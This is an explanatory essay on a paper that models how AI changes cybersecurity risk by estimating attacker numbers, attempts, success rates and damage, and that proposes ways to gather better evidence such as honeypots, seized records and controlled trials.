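To estimate how much harm AI adds, analysts need to know how many people will use it as well as what it can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore separately estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, then multiplies the four. It covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it estimates the four quantities with almost no AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI that can solve every task in two standard hacking tests.

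Nine cybersecurity experts made the AI estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the other quantities have no such limit. Still, how many new people AI will attract is among the questions the experts agreed on least.

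For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those from human experts but estimated some other quantities up to 70% lower. Their estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human estimate. The eight scenarios may therefore understate the number of new attackers.

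With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one. Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers. According to the paper, the decrease may also be an artefact of how these experts expressed uncertainty.

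The largest estimated proportional increase was for amateur phishing. This seems at odds with the fact that phishing did not clearly rise after ChatGPT appeared, but the estimates concern later models that can also gather information about victims. The paper also examined whether AI was leading attackers to take on bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, it estimated that many more attackers would attack small companies but hardly any more would attack large ones.

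Separating the four quantities is useful, but it doesn't show whether the new attackers are succeeding. Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers make 10 attempts each and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 50 successes. With AI, 150 attackers make 12 attempts each and succeed 6% of the time on average, which gives 108 successes. The table shows two ways the attackers could reach that total.

| | Success rate, original 100 | Success rate, 50 newcomers | Successes by newcomers | Total successes |
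|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does equally well | 6% | 6% | 36 | 108 |
| Newcomers always fail | 9% | 0% | 0 | 108 |

Newcomers account for 36 of the 58 added successes in the first case and none in the second. The paper's method would attribute 53% of the increase to the larger number of attackers in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would need a separate success rate for the newcomers. Modeling amateurs and professionals separately helps, but abilities also vary within each group.

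The method works worst for the attacks that would best show a threshold crossing. If amateurs never attack a kind of target today, the starting number of attackers is zero, so there is no past rate to adjust. Even for common attacks, the data are poor, because criminals publicise their successes and victims may hide attacks or never notice them.

### Telling new successes from faster old ones

Different explanations for a rise in AI-assisted attacks predict different patterns:

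| If AI mainly... | First-time successful attackers | Successes per experienced attacker | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unskilled people missing abilities | More | Little change | Rises among the unskilled |
| Makes experienced criminals faster | Little change | More | Little change |
| Lets unskilled people try many more targets | More | Little change | Little change or a fall |
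| Replaces services that criminals used to buy | Little change | Little change | Little change |

In the last row, the main sign would be lower spending on those services. Several of these are probably happening at once, so researchers would need to estimate how much each contributes.

Attackers' histories would be the most useful evidence. Police who seize a hacker's computer may find out what the person had tried before using AI, how often, and where they got stuck. A record of repeated failures at one stage, followed by success against similar targets with AI, would be much better evidence than a list of basic questions put to a chatbot. Researchers would still need to compare that record with those of hackers who kept trying without AI.

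Researchers also need a record of failures. Decoy systems, which are built to look like real targets and record attacks, can capture failed attempts regardless of which company's AI the attacker used. Decoys can't easily identify the person behind each attempt, so they would work best alongside AI companies' account records. RAND recommends a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To answer this question, the database would have to include failed attempts.

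Interruptions to AI services could show which attackers depend on them. If a service goes down for a day, an experienced criminal can keep working more slowly, while someone who needs it for every step has to stop. Bans are a less reliable test, because attackers can switch to another company's model and because companies choose whom to ban. Even an outage would show only that an attacker relied on AI that day, not whether they could have learned the skill or bought it elsewhere.

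A new trial could directly compare AI with the alternatives. One group of novices would use an AI agent, a second would have only free tools and the internet, and a third would also get harmless versions of the kits and services that criminals sell. If the third group did as well as the first, AI would mostly be replacing something attackers could already buy. Researchers could also run the trial with people who fail at only one stage of an attack, and with defenders who respond to the attack.
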